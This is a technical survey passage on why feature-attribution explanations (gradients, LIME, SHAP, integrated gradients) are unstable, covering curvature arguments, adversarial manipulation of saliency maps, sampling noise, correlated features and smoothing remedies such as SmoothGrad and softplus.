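Some of the researchers behind MetaQuantus also developed Quantus, a software library. According to *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), Quantus is among the most comprehensive toolkits, with over 30 measures. These include max-sensitivity, the local Lipschitz estimate, the faithfulness correlation, entropy and a Gini-based measure of sparseness. OpenXAI provides datasets and trained models as well as measures. Its public leaderboard has reported relative input stability and a fidelity measure, which is the change in predicted probability after perturbing the features marked as important in an explanation.

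Researchers were still using Quantus in the second half of 2026. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) attributes conflicting results in earlier studies to inconsistent settings, and uses Quantus to apply the same settings throughout. Shared settings make the methods easier to compare, but may still favour one of them, as the noise level probably favoured SmoothGrad. Repeating the comparison with several radii and distances would show whether the ranking depends on them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree.

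Available computation limits how much stability testing researchers can do, because every perturbation needs a new explanation. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) measures fidelity on 1,000 images but average sensitivity on only 100 of them.

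## Curved decision functions and worst-case perturbations

A stability score measures how much an explanation changes between similar inputs, but not why it changes. Gradient explanations change in large part because a function can have very different slopes at two points where it has the same value.

### Different slopes at the same height

To first order, a small perturbation δ has these effects on a model f:

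change in output ≈ ∇f(x)·δ

change in gradient ≈ H(x)δ

Here ∇f is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Each entry of H measures how fast the slope for one feature changes as another feature changes. If δ is at right angles to the gradient, the output stays almost constant, but Hδ can still be large.

In the loan model, the joint penalty is 4 times the product of credit history and credit use, so the slope for each is 4 times the value of the other. Suppose one applicant has values of 0.6 for history and 0.4 for credit use, and another has 0.4 and 0.6. Both have a joint penalty of 0.96. The slopes for history and credit use are 1.6 and 2.4 for the first applicant but 2.4 and 1.6 for the second, so the order of the two reasons is reversed even though the output is the same.

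A linear model doesn't have this problem, because its gradient is the same list of weights everywhere. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its Hessian is zero except at the kinks where the pieces meet and the gradient jumps.

For example, a small ReLU network can compute the larger of two numbers. For the input (0.501, 0.500), the output is 0.501 and the gradient is (1, 0). For (0.500, 0.501), the output is still 0.501 but the gradient is (0, 1), so all the credit moves to the other feature. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero switches in the same way, because the whole path from the baseline lies on one side of the kink. SHAP gives each feature about 0.25 in both cases.

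### Why small changes to many pixels add up

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, which appeared at a conference in 2019, used the Hessian to argue that explanations become more fragile as the number of features grows. Their simplest case is a single non-linear unit, f(x) = g(w·x), which adds up the features with weights w and passes the sum through a curve g. A perturbation δ changes every feature's score by the same proportion:

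relative change ≈ (w·δ) × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If no feature may change by more than ε, the largest possible w·δ comes from moving each feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The result is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose that the d weights are equal in size and have a total Euclidean length of 1. Each weight is then 1/√d, and the absolute weights add up to √d. The table shows w·δ for a change of 0.01 per feature:

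| Number of features | Chosen perturbation | Random signs (typical size) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3,072 (a 32 × 32 colour image) | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| 150,528 (a 224 × 224 colour image) | 3.9 | 0.01 |

When the signs are random, most contributions cancel, so adding features makes no difference. A search can therefore find much larger changes than random noise produces. A first-order approximation is inaccurate for an effect as large as 3.9, so the last row shows only that the change isn't small.

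The argument depends on how one measures the size of a perturbation. The Euclidean length of the chosen perturbation also grows with √d, so the number of features would stop mattering if that length were limited instead. A limit per pixel makes sense for images, because people rarely notice a tiny change to every pixel. However, Ghorbani and colleagues also assume that the input has a fixed length, so that g″/g′ doesn't depend on the number of features. If that length were 1, the 150,528 values would typically be about 0.0026 each, and a change of 0.01 would be nearly four times a typical value. The argument is more convincing for networks that keep pixels on a fixed scale.

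A single unit also can't explain why the ranking of features changes, since every score changes by the same factor. It can't explain why the output stays the same either, because the perturbation that changes the scores most also changes the output most. Ghorbani and colleagues show that these two perturbations differ when there is a second layer. If the hidden units' weights are at right angles, the gradient changes fastest when the perturbation follows one unit's weights, while the output changes fastest along a mixture of all the units' weights.

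A model with just two units shows how this happens. One unit reads the left half of a 224 × 224 colour image and the other reads the right half, each with weights of equal size and total length 1. Each unit applies softplus, ln(1 + eˢ), a smooth version of ReLU, to its weighted sum, and the model adds the two outputs. If the weighted sums are 1 on the left and −1 on the right, the left half gets 73% of the credit. Swapping the sums leaves the output unchanged but reduces the left half's credit to 27%. Each half has 75,264 values, so changing each by 0.0073 is enough for the swap. That is less than 2 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

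In a trained network, the direction that most affects the prediction also differed from the one that most affects the explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the two for 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10 and describe them as orthogonal (at right angles).

### Random and chosen perturbations

For their main experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, had labelled correctly. They explained the predictions with the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. They rescaled each explanation's scores to sum to 1, so that only changes in the relative importance of pixels would count.

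One study compared random noise, which raised or lowered every pixel value by a fixed amount, with perturbations chosen by a search. The search altered an image in many small steps to make its explanation less like the original. It changed no pixel by more than the same fixed amount and accepted only images that the model still gave the same label. One version of the search lowered the scores of the most important pixels, another moved the heat map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third shifted the scores towards a chosen region.

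Random noise of size 8, on the 0 to 255 scale, reduced the overlap of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels to under 30% for all three methods. This overstates the change a person would see, because those pixels are only about 2% of the image and the overlap ignores how far the high scores moved. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise changed small areas of the heat maps but didn't substantially change their overall shape.

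The chosen perturbations were far more effective, and they changed how a viewer would interpret the explanation. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the search moved the focus of all three explanations to a cloud above the truck, but the network still recognised the truck. Moving the centre of mass caused the most visible changes. Across the dataset, the network's confidence didn't change significantly.

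Integrated gradients was the hardest method to disturb, probably because it averages slopes along the path from the baseline to the input. Moving the input by δ moves the midpoint of that path by only half of δ, and points near the baseline hardly move. Kinks and sharp bends close to the input therefore affect only part of the average.

The explanations of CIFAR-10 images were less fragile than those of ImageNet images, as the dimension argument predicts. This is weak support for the argument because the experiments also used different networks for the two datasets.

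Ghorbani and colleagues found the same problem in influence functions, which explain a prediction by estimating how much each training example affected it. They trained the last layer of an Inception network on 1,000 photographs to tell roses from sunflowers, then perturbed 200 test images to reduce the influence of the three most influential training images. With perturbations of size 8, an average of only two of the top five training images stayed in the top five, and the influence scores before and after were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise of about size 10 reduced the rank correlation only to 0.8. For one sunflower image, the perturbation changed which training images ranked as most influential, from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, even though the network became more confident that the image was a sunflower.

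### Reproducing a chosen explanation

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that a search for perturbations can produce a clear explanation that someone has chosen in advance. Such an explanation may not warn a user that something is wrong, as a noisy one might. The paper's best-known example is a photograph whose heat map spells out the message "this explanation was manipulated".

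The experiments tested six explanation methods on VGG-16, another image classifier: the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution. For each method, the search was run on 100 randomly selected images. It made small changes to an image until the explanation resembled that of another randomly chosen image. A picture of a dog, for example, could get the heat map of a picture of a cat.

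The manipulated explanations closely matched their targets for all six methods. Every image kept its label, and the typical change in the whole list of class probabilities was about 0.001. Dombrowski and colleagues got comparable results on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and also succeeded on CIFAR-10. The searches took hundreds or thousands of steps and used the network's internals, so such images are very unlikely to arise by accident. The experiments therefore matter most where someone has a reason to mislead the reader of an explanation.

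### A limit from curvature

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the gradient results with geometry. The inputs that share one output value form a surface, like a contour line on a map. The gradient is always at right angles to this surface, just as the steepest way up a hill is at right angles to the contour. Moving along a curved surface therefore changes the gradient's direction but leaves the output unchanged.

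Their theorem limits how far it can turn. Let n be the gradient rescaled to length 1, which leaves the relative importance of the features unchanged. For two nearby inputs p and q on the same surface,

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, q)

where λ is the sharpest curvature of the surface in the neighbourhood and d(p, q) is the length of the shortest route from p to q along the surface.

For a model that outputs x₁² + x₂², the surfaces of equal output are circles, and the curvature of a circle is 1 divided by its radius. On the circle of radius 0.1, the curvature is 10. The inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are a quarter of the circle apart, a distance of 0.157 along the arc, so the theorem's upper bound on the change in the normalized gradient is 1.57. The true change is 1.41, since the normalized gradient turns from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and all the credit moves from one feature to the other. On a circle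 of radius 10, a move of the same length would turn the gradient by less than one degree.

The route along the surface between two inputs can be much longer than the straight line between them. If the surface folds back on itself, two inputs can be almost identical yet far apart along the surface, and the theorem then allows their explanations to be completely different.

The curvature in the theorem is the Hessian's effect along the surface, divided by the length of the gradient. Surfaces can therefore bend sharply where the gradient changes quickly or where it is close to zero. Because of the second case, the theorem requires the gradient to stay above some minimum length.

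At a kink in a ReLU network the curvature is infinite, so the theorem gives no limit. With softplus units the curvature is at most βC, where β sets how sharply each unit bends and C is the product of the sizes of the weights in every layer. Lowering β lowers the limit, which is how one smoothing remedy works. In a deep network, C may be too large for the limit to be useful as a number. Ghorbani and colleagues derive a similar limit from layer weights and warn that such limits are rarely tight.

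The upper limit shows that large changes between nearby inputs need either sharp curvature or a long route between them, but it can't prove that sharp curvature caused the changes in the experiments. The theorem covers only the gradient, although the manipulation also worked on methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation. Dombrowski and colleagues expect similar results for those methods but didn't prove them. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) extends the curvature account to integrated gradients, though only for a single-layer model.

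### Whether the method or the model is at fault

Ghorbani and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the explanation methods are broken. They conclude that the difference between the heat maps before and after a perturbation is "fundamentally due to the network itself being fragile". A gradient is supposed to measure how the output responds to infinitely small changes at one input. A perturbation produces a different input, and the gradient can be correct at both.

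The model that outputs the larger of two numbers supports this view. Its gradient is (1, 0) at (0.501, 0.500) and (0, 1) at (0.500, 0.501). Each gradient is exactly right at its own input, so a fidelity test with small enough perturbations would give both explanations a perfect score. The mistake is to assume that either one also describes the neighbouring input. Whether anyone should want a stable explanation of such an irregular model is a separate question.

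This defence works best for the plain gradient, which can be checked against a precise definition. It is harder to apply to methods whose scores have no such definition, because there is no independent way to tell whether a changed explanation is correct.

### Vision transformers

The early experiments used convolutional networks, mostly with ReLU. Vision transformers instead divide an image into patches and use attention to weight and combine information from them. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, point out that these models already use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. They therefore have no ReLU kinks, but their surfaces of equal output can still be sharply curved.

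Recent experiments confirm that smooth units don't solve the problem. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, compared ResNet-18, a convolutional network, with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet. Their method makes a single faint change to an image, and needs only the model's predictions and explanations, not its weights. They measured the total change in the scores as a percentage of the original scores, so two heat maps of equal strength with nothing in common would differ by 200%. These are the results for one of their weaker settings:

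| Explanation and perturbation | ResNet-18 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP, chosen | 49.0% | 88.6% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP, random noise | 41.9% | 41.1% |
| Gradient, chosen | 56.4% | 57.7% |
| Gradient, random noise | 45.7% | 30.3% |

The chosen perturbations changed the models' confidence by less than 1.5 percentage points on average. Pesce and colleagues conclude that the transformer's explanations are more vulnerable, although its predictions are steadier. Its DeepLIFT SHAP explanations are clearly more vulnerable, but its gradient explanations are almost as stable as the other model's at this setting and clearly worse only under stronger perturbations. The random noise also altered the images less than the chosen perturbations did, which accounts for some of the difference in their effects.

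Random noise alone can have very different effects on different architectures. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, the average max-sensitivity of the gradient was 0.77 on ResNet-50, 2.69 on ViT-B/16 and 0.80 on MobileViT, which combines the two designs. For Grad-CAM++, it rose from 0.19 on ResNet-50 to 17.2 on ViT-B/16. A few images dominate that last average. In a second run on 100 images, the median was 2.0 and the worst image scored 523. The paper attributes this to Grad-CAM++ dividing by a sum of higher derivatives, which can come close to zero when every patch attends to every other. If so, the instability comes partly from the method's formula, and the defence of the plain gradient doesn't extend to Grad-CAM++.

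Some explanations of transformers don't use gradients. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can produce a heat map by comparing each image patch with a word. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) searched for small changes to images that would redirect this map. In one example, they moved it towards "ground" while CLIP still identified a bench. On ImageNet, no class probability changed by more than 0.004 across three versions of CLIP.

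The word "redirect" overstates how much the heat maps changed. Babadi and Karimipour report an intersection over union of 0.45 to 0.55 for the highest-scoring patches, equivalent to a top-k overlap of about 62% to 71%. On Flickr30k, another set of photographs, the overlap was at least 84%. The model's internal summary of the image also changed noticeably in some cases, with a cosine similarity of about 0.81 for two of the three versions on ImageNet. The prediction uses that summary, but the heat map uses the separate patches, so part of the problem may be that the map never described the prediction closely.

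For attention weights, another common explanation, Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the largest possible change depends on how concentrated the attention can become, not on the curvature of the output. The weights add up to 1. If all the attention can go to one patch, it can also move entirely to another, which changes the weights by a Euclidean distance of 1.41. If a layer always spreads its attention evenly, the weights can't change. The result allows perturbations of any size, so it doesn't show how much a small one would change the weights.

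Attacks on a model's predictions are a poor test of its explanations, because they could miss perturbations that change the explanations. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, used perturbations of up to 8/255 that were designed to make a transformer misclassify images, then checked how well its heat maps still outlined the main object. With Transformer Attribution, 73% of pixels were correct, compared with 80% in an earlier study without perturbations. With Grad-CAM, 67% were correct, slightly above the earlier study's 64%. Babadi and Karimipour likewise found that standard attacks on predictions didn't shift CLIP's heat maps in the way their own search did, even when the attacks could change the image much more. Both results fit the two-layer analysis, in which the output and the explanation are most sensitive in different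 directions.

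## Instability from sampling, correlated features and feature selection

LIME often gives different explanations for exactly the same input, because each run draws new, randomly altered copies of that input. Curvature can't explain this kind of instability. Correlated features also make explanations unstable, since credit can move between them with almost no loss of fit. Limiting an explanation to a short list of features can do the same, because a tiny change in the scores can change which features make the list.

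### Different explanations for the same input

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on one record from a breast cancer dataset. The model was a random forest of 500 trees, and each run used 1,000 random points to select five of the 30 features. LIME consistently selected only three features, and their order varied.

Software that estimates SHAP values by sampling has the same problem. In the loan model, the estimate for credit history is 4 times the share of sampled orders in which it comes after credit use. Its true value is 2, below the 2.5 for recent inquiries. With 20 random orders, about a quarter of runs wrongly rank either credit history or credit use above recent inquiries, compared with about 1% of runs with 100 orders.

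*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) gives an example from German credit data. For one applicant whom the model confidently classed as a bad risk, rerunning the same software produced a substantially different list of reasons.

Some methods, such as the gradient and TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for tree-based models), have no sampling noise because they involve no random draws. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports a variance of zero over ten runs of TreeSHAP and 0.007 for KernelSHAP, which uses sampling. The variance between different models was 0.145, so sampling was a minor cause of disagreement in that study.

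### Separating noise from sensitivity to the input

To find out how much of a change is noise, an evaluator can explain each input several times with different random seeds. Let E(x) be the average explanation of x over many runs, and V(x) the variance of the scores between runs, added up over the features. For independent runs,

mean squared distance between two runs on x = 2V(x)

mean squared distance between a run on x and a run on x′ = ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖² + V(x) + V(x′)

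Suppose the first quantity is 0.08 for both inputs and the second is 0.10. The real change is then √(0.10 − 0.08) ≈ 0.14, but an evaluator who ignored the noise would report √0.10 ≈ 0.32.

The local Lipschitz estimate amplifies sampling noise because it divides by the distance between the inputs. Noise of 0.28 gives a ratio of 28 for inputs 0.01 apart and 280 for inputs 0.001 apart. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't mention controlling for this, so part of LIME's poor result in their digit experiment may be due to sampling noise.

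Using the same seed for both inputs cancels much of the noise, because LIME then makes the same random changes to each. Fixing the seed in a finished product is less helpful. A loan applicant would get the same reasons every time, but those reasons would still depend on an arbitrary choice of seed.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced numerical features with ranges and measured how the explanations changed. LIME's scores changed in all six conditions, but the change exceeded the variation between repeated runs in only two. The paper recommends that anyone who blames a design choice for unstable explanations also report the run-to-run variation, which only takes some extra runs. To measure this variation for rankings, *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of runs.

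### Reducing and reporting the noise

The simplest remedy is to draw more random points. Quadrupling the number of points roughly halves the noise, and *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of points grows. The known guarantees are too loose to show how many points to use. One in *GLIME* (2023) includes a factor of 2⁴ᵈ for d features, which is about 10²⁴ for an image divided into 20 regions. For such images, *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 200 to 20,000 points were enough, depending on the image and the precision required.

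In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) propose two ways to detect the problem. The Variables Stability Index is the average top-k overlap between pairs of runs. The Coefficients Stability Index puts a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient and counts how often the intervals from two runs overlap. They tested both on a model of Italian loan data, running LIME ten times for one customer and keeping seven features. The runs agreed with suitable settings, but each run gave a different explanation when the neighbourhood width and regression penalty were badly chosen. The check took under 12 seconds on a laptop.

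A low coefficient index is a clear warning, but a high one doesn't mean that the coefficients are close. If the confidence intervals have the right width, those from two runs will overlap more than 99% of the time, however noisy the coefficients are. Stable settings can still fit the model badly, so *OptiLIME* (2020), by Visani and two of the same colleagues, looks for the most stable settings that give an adequate local fit.

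**S-LIME**, from Zhou and colleagues, decides how many points to draw. Lasso adds features one at a time, each time choosing the feature most correlated with whatever the surrogate hasn't yet accounted for. S-LIME accepts a choice only if the best candidate's correlation, c₁, is far enough ahead of the runner-up's, c₂:

c₁ − c₂ > z √(2s²/n)

Here n is the number of points, s² is the variance across points of the difference between the two candidates, and z is 1.64 for a 5% risk that a rerun would reverse the order. If the gap is too small, S-LIME draws more points and starts again. With s = 1, separating correlations of 0.31 and 0.29 takes about 13,500 points, while separating 0.301 and 0.299 takes about 1.35 million. No number of points can separate an exact tie, so S-LIME limits how many it draws.

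The table shows the average Jaccard index over 20 runs. The index is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either list. The sepsis model is a neural network with 600 inputs.

| Record | Features compared | LIME | S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Breast cancer | Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis, first patient | Top 1 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
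| Sepsis, first patient | Top 5 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Sepsis, second patient | Top 1 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Sepsis, second patient | Top 5 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

LIME used 1,000 points, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for breast cancer and 100,000 for sepsis. Much of the improvement must come from the extra points, and the test shows when they are needed.

**BayesLIME**, from Slack and colleagues, instead reports a range for each score. With 100 points, between 91% and 97% of its 95% intervals, depending on the dataset, contained the value LIME gives with 10,000 points. The SHAP version was less reliable, at 88% to 98%. The method also estimates how many more points it needs to narrow an interval. It needs more where the linear surrogate fits badly, so poor fidelity makes an explanation noisier as well as less accurate.

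Slack and colleagues report that their methods improved the local Lipschitz estimate by 53% on average. Given the same sampled points, BayesLIME's central scores are identical to LIME's, so the gain probably comes from a sampling scheme that favours points where the surrogate is least certain. The intervals cover only sampling noise, so BayesLIME can give a narrow interval around a misleading score if no linear surrogate describes the model well.

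### How credit moves between correlated features

More sampling doesn't help when two features are barely distinguishable in the data. Suppose X₁ and X₂ each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.99, and the model's output is X₁ + X₂. A surrogate with coefficients (1, 1) matches the model exactly, but one with coefficients (2, 0), which gives X₂ no credit, still accounts for 99.5% of the variation in the output.

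Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, use this model to show that a perfect fit doesn't guarantee stable coefficients. Their method takes the features with the largest average SHAP values and fits one linear surrogate to the model's output over a whole dataset. The coefficients are

β = Σ⁻¹g

where Σ contains the correlations between the features, and g contains each feature's covariance with the output. In this example g is (1 + ρ, 1 + ρ), which gives β = (1, 1). If the first covariance rises by a small amount δ and the second falls by δ, then

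change in β = δ/(1 − ρ) × (1, −1)

At ρ = 0.99, the disturbance grows by a factor of 100, so changing g from (1.99, 1.99) to (2.00, 1.98) changes the coefficients from (1, 1) to (2, 0).

| Correlation ρ | Amplification, 1/(1 − ρ) | Variation that coefficients (2, 0) account for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 95% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99.5% |

If both covariances rise by 0.01 instead, each coefficient rises by only 0.005. The data therefore determine the sum of the two coefficients very well, but not how that sum is divided between the features.

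The disturbance in this example requires either a changed model or an imperfect fit. A new sample alone wouldn't cause it, because any sample from X₁ + X₂ gives coefficients of exactly 1 and 1. Retraining might produce a model that computes 2X₁, whose outputs would be almost the same on ordinary data. Its correct coefficients are (2, 0), so the explanation should change. If the fit is imperfect, the surrogate's errors affect the coefficients, and at ρ = 0.99 each coefficient's standard error is about seven times what it would be with uncorrelated features.

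Kim and colleagues also measured stability on real data by refitting the surrogate to 50 resamples of each dataset. On California housing data, the surrogate had a fidelity of 0.78 (where 1 is perfect), but its coefficients changed by an average of 65% of their overall size. On concrete strength data, fidelity was only 0.60, but the coefficients changed by 12%. The experiment doesn't show whether correlation caused the difference.

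For tabular data, LIME avoids part of this problem by drawing each feature independently. The two features are then uncorrelated in its random points, so the surrogate can separate their effects. However, many of those points are unrealistic, and the model's outputs there may depend on chance details of training.

SHAP scores must also add up to a fixed total, so if a correlated group's total stays the same, whatever one feature gains the others lose. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) calculates that for a pair of features, this doubles the variance of the difference between their scores, compared with independent scores that vary equally. Its main result is that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose one training run produces a model that relies on X₁ and the next produces one that relies on X₂. A faithful ranking has to change between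 runs, a stable ranking is wrong for one of the models, and a ranking that ties the two features is incomplete.

*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) warns that SHAP may also split the credit between correlated features or give them opposite signs. Splitting can remove an important factor from a short list. If two nearly identical features share a credit of 0.5 equally, each gets 0.25 and ranks below an unrelated feature with 0.3.

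### Small score changes and short lists

Suppose credit use scores 0.301 and credit history 0.299 for one applicant, and the scores are swapped for the next. The full attributions differ by a Euclidean distance of 0.003. If the bank shows only the top feature and its score, the explanation changes from (0.301, 0) to (0, 0.301), a distance of 0.43, which is about 150 times as large.

The stability of a list of the top k features depends on the gap between the kth and (k+1)th highest scores. If no score can change by more than ε, a gap of over 2ε guarantees the same list. Gaps are often much smaller. When Visani and colleagues applied LIME to a model with 100 features, it rated almost all of them about equally important. Zhou and colleagues tested LIME on a formula that includes the terms 5.2x₄ and 5x₅. The top three features were the same in all 20 runs, but the results imply that the fourth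 was x₄ in about half of the runs and x₅ in the rest.

### The theorem on sparse algorithms

A learning algorithm is sparse if it gives many features a weight of zero. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, prove that a sparse algorithm can't be stable. They measure stability by removing one example from the training data, retraining, and recording how much the error on a test case changes. An algorithm is stable if the largest such change, over every possible training set, removed example and test case, shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. Ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, meets this definition, but Lasso doesn't. The definition concerns changes in prediction error, not whether similar inputs get similar explanations.

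Lasso can be unstable when two features are nearly identical. Suppose two columns match in every training example except one, where the first column is 0, the second is 10 and the correct output is 0. With that example in the data, Lasso can put all its weight on the first column and predict the example perfectly. Without it, the columns are identical and Lasso can use either. If it uses the second, its error on the omitted example may be large, no matter how many other examples there are. Ridge regression divides the weight between identical columns, so it is more stable but keeps both features.

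The theorem applies only partly to LIME, which often uses Lasso to select features, with the random points as training data. The theorem concerns the worst possible dataset, and LIME's independently drawn points rarely contain identical columns. If the features have clearly different effects, as in the additive model with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, Lasso selects the same ones every time once it has enough points. The theorem is also about prediction errors, not lists of features. When Lasso selects one of two nearly identical features instead of the other, the list changes but the surrogate's predictions on ordinary data hardly change.

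Stability also depends on the choice of penalty. Wibisono, Rosasco and Poggio (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Uniform Stability of Regularization Algorithms*, prove that a strongly convex penalty (roughly, one that curves upwards everywhere) gives this kind of stability. Adding a small squared penalty to Lasso's makes it strongly convex. The combined method can still drop irrelevant features, but it keeps both copies of a duplicated one. Stability therefore conflicts with dropping *redundant* features, but a short explanation that leaves out only irrelevant ones can be stable.

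### Easing the conflict between simplicity and stability

When several features are tied for the last place on a list, a fixed length forces an arbitrary choice between them. A designer can avoid this by letting the length vary and ending the list at a large gap in the scores. For example, if the scores are 0.40, 0.39 and 0.10, a list of two features is more stable than a list of one.

Grouping correlated features can make an explanation shorter and more stable, because their total credit is well determined even when the split between them isn't. But grouping loses some detail. If a model uses only one of two correlated features, an applicant can't tell from the group score which one to check for errors.

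*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) provides tests of which feature ranks would stay the same if the explanation were rerun. With a 5% error limit, the tests couldn't confirm even the top feature for over a quarter of inputs. In the best case they confirmed the top six. An interface could show features as equally important when the test can't separate them. Reporting these ties makes the explanation longer but doesn't hide the uncertainty.

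Selection frequencies give similar information. *Stability Selection* (2008) repeats feature selection on many random subsamples of the data and keeps the features selected in more than a set share of them. The equivalent for LIME is to run it repeatedly and report how often each feature made the list. *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (2018) offers a stability measure with confidence intervals, which helps to test whether one method's lists are more stable than another's.

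How often a feature is selected doesn't measure how important it is, though. With enough random points, a feature barely ahead of its rival will appear in every run. Frequencies can also understate the importance of correlated features. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) points out that Lasso tends to choose one feature from a highly correlated group, which divides the selections among the group's members. If one of two near-copies appears in every run, each might appear in only half of them and rank below a weaker feature that appears in 70%. Counting the group as one item corrects this.

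Credit history and credit use have equal SHAP values in the loan model, so a notice with three reasons has to leave out one of them at random. Listing the two together as a single reason removes the tie, and three reasons then cover the whole score.

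## Smoothing and training methods that make explanations more stable

Drawing more samples reduces the randomness in LIME, but it can't steady an explanation that changes because the model's slopes change. A designer can then either smooth the explanation and leave the model alone, or train a model whose slopes change more slowly. Smoothing takes less computation and works on a model already in use. Training can also make explanations shorter, but it often makes the model less accurate.

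### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad comes from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*. It adds random Gaussian noise to an input, computes the gradient, repeats this n times and averages the results:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + noise), where the noise has standard deviation σ for each feature

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values usually worked well, and that using more than 50 samples made little difference. They also followed the slopes for one pixel along a short path between two images that look identical to a person. The network classified every image on the path correctly, but the slopes fluctuated sharply, which suggests that a local average is more meaningful than the slope at one point. They judged the heat maps by eye, so the paper gives no figure for the gain in stability. Adding noise to the training images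 also made the maps cleaner, and combining this with averaging worked best.

For a model that outputs the larger of two numbers, the gradient is (1, 0) at (0.501, 0.500) and (0, 1) at (0.500, 0.501), a change of 1.41. With σ = 0.1, many of the noisy copies of each input fall on each side of the line where the two numbers are equal. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of these copies and gives about (0.503, 0.497) and (0.497, 0.503), a change of 0.008.

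Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, derive a general limit. If G is the length of the model's steepest gradient, they state that

‖SmoothGrad(x) − SmoothGrad(x′)‖ ≤ G/(2σ) × ‖x − x′‖

This limit doesn't depend on the number of features. However, the constant is too small by a factor of 2, because the proof uses a distance between probability distributions without the factor of ½ in its definition. In the example above, G is 1 and the stated constant is 5, but the explanation changes by 5.6 times the distance between the inputs. The limit holds with a constant of G/σ.

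Raising σ lowers the limit, but the explanation then describes a wider neighbourhood and less of the input itself. The limit also applies to the exact average. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, explanations with a larger σ needed more samples to converge.

The limit is of little use for images. SmoothGrad's output can't be longer than G, so two explanations can't differ by more than 2G, and the limit adds information only for inputs less than 2σ apart. That distance is 0.2 when σ = 0.1 and pixels run from 0 to 1, but changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by one brightness step out of 255 moves the image by 1.5.

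The same paper covers C-LIME, a simplified LIME for continuous features. It fits a linear model to Gaussian samples around the input, with equal weights and no limit on the number of features. As the number of samples grows, its coefficients converge to SmoothGrad's output, so it has the same limit. The result doesn't extend to LIME software that sorts features into ranges. On data about company bankruptcies and online shopping, the two methods gave nearly the same explanations with only 100 samples. SmoothGrad was more stable for a given number of samples, and its stability levelled off at around 200.

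Gaussian noise can also produce impossible inputs. A black pixel has a value of 0, so about half of its noisy copies have negative values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise left in SmoothGrad's maps to such samples and proposes adapting the sampling to avoid them.

### Replacing the kinks

Softplus smoothing removes the kinks in a ReLU network. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU in a trained network with (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βs)) and compute the explanation from this smoother copy, while the original network still makes the predictions. A smaller β gives a smoother curve, and a value around 1 worked well in their tests.

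The model that outputs the larger of a and b can be written as b + ReLU(a − b). With β = 1, its gradient is almost exactly (0.5, 0.5) at both of the inputs above, and the change in the gradient between them falls from 1.41 to 0.0007.

The main advantage of softplus smoothing over SmoothGrad is that it takes less computation. It needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every sample, typically 10 to 50. For a single-layer network, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that softplus smoothing equals SmoothGrad with infinitely many samples and a noise distribution close to Gaussian. For deeper networks, they observe only that the two methods produce similar-looking maps.

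Lowering β restored the original explanation for images that had been manipulated to produce a false one, both for the gradient and for layer-wise relevance propagation. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation instead, but these attacks were much less successful than attacks on unsmoothed explanations. SmoothGrad gave about the same protection. Vision transformers with GELU units have no ReLU kinks for softplus smoothing to replace.

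### Averaging over similar records

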